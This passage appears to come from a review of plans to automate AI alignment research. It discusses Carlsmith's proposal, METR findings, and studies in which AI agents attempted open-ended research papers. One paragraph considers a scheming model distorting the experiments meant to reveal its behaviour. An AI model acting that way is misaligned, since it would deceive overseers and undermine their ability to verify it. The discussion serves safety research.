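The plan depends on the move from the second step to the third, where methods that work on questions with known answers must also work on questions such as what it means for a machine to have a goal. Carlsmith accepts that experiments on such questions are harder, because the truth is harder to establish and experts agree less about what good work looks like. He suggests, among other things, studying oversight in other subjects and hoping that the lessons carry over.

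He has some reasons for optimism. People would need to evaluate research only at the level of the best human experts, which is easier than evaluating superhuman work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in fields such as business strategy. He also thinks building a trustworthy automated researcher may not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

Carlsmith acknowledges that deciding whether an AI is safe enough to trust is partly a conceptual problem. A scheming model could also distort the experiments meant to show how it behaves. He would therefore use a model that might be scheming, if at all, only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until they can rule out scheming.

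Researchers could test a method for evaluating conceptual claims on old claims that later became testable, such as early ideas about deceptive models. The method would have to pick out the claims that experiments went on to support, using models whose training data ends before those experiments. Success would be encouraging, although claims that became testable may differ from those that never do.

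Current models do not seem good at judging conceptual work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Both results concern current models, while Carlsmith's plan relies on methods that automated researchers would still have to develop.

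### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only easily verified tasks. They also regard alignment as only one part of managing AI risks and want more work on making society resilient.

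All three took part in the study they cite as evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They also spent less than half of their budget.

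AI reviewers had already raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and they never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This gives Carlsmith's first step some support, since both people and AI reviewers could recognise poor empirical work, but it also shows that good evaluation does not by itself produce good research.

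Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Stronger models have come out since. The study is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it can't show that the gap is growing. That would take repeated tests of open-ended research over time, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run.

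*Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each and graded their papers with checklists. Almost every paper scored zero under the strictest rule. However, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments or proper training logs, so the zeros do not measure only the quality of the ideas. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect result on the research integrity checks for 11 of its 15 papers, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had one for 6. Checklists can therefore measure progress on parts of open-ended research even when the overall score barely distinguishes the agents.
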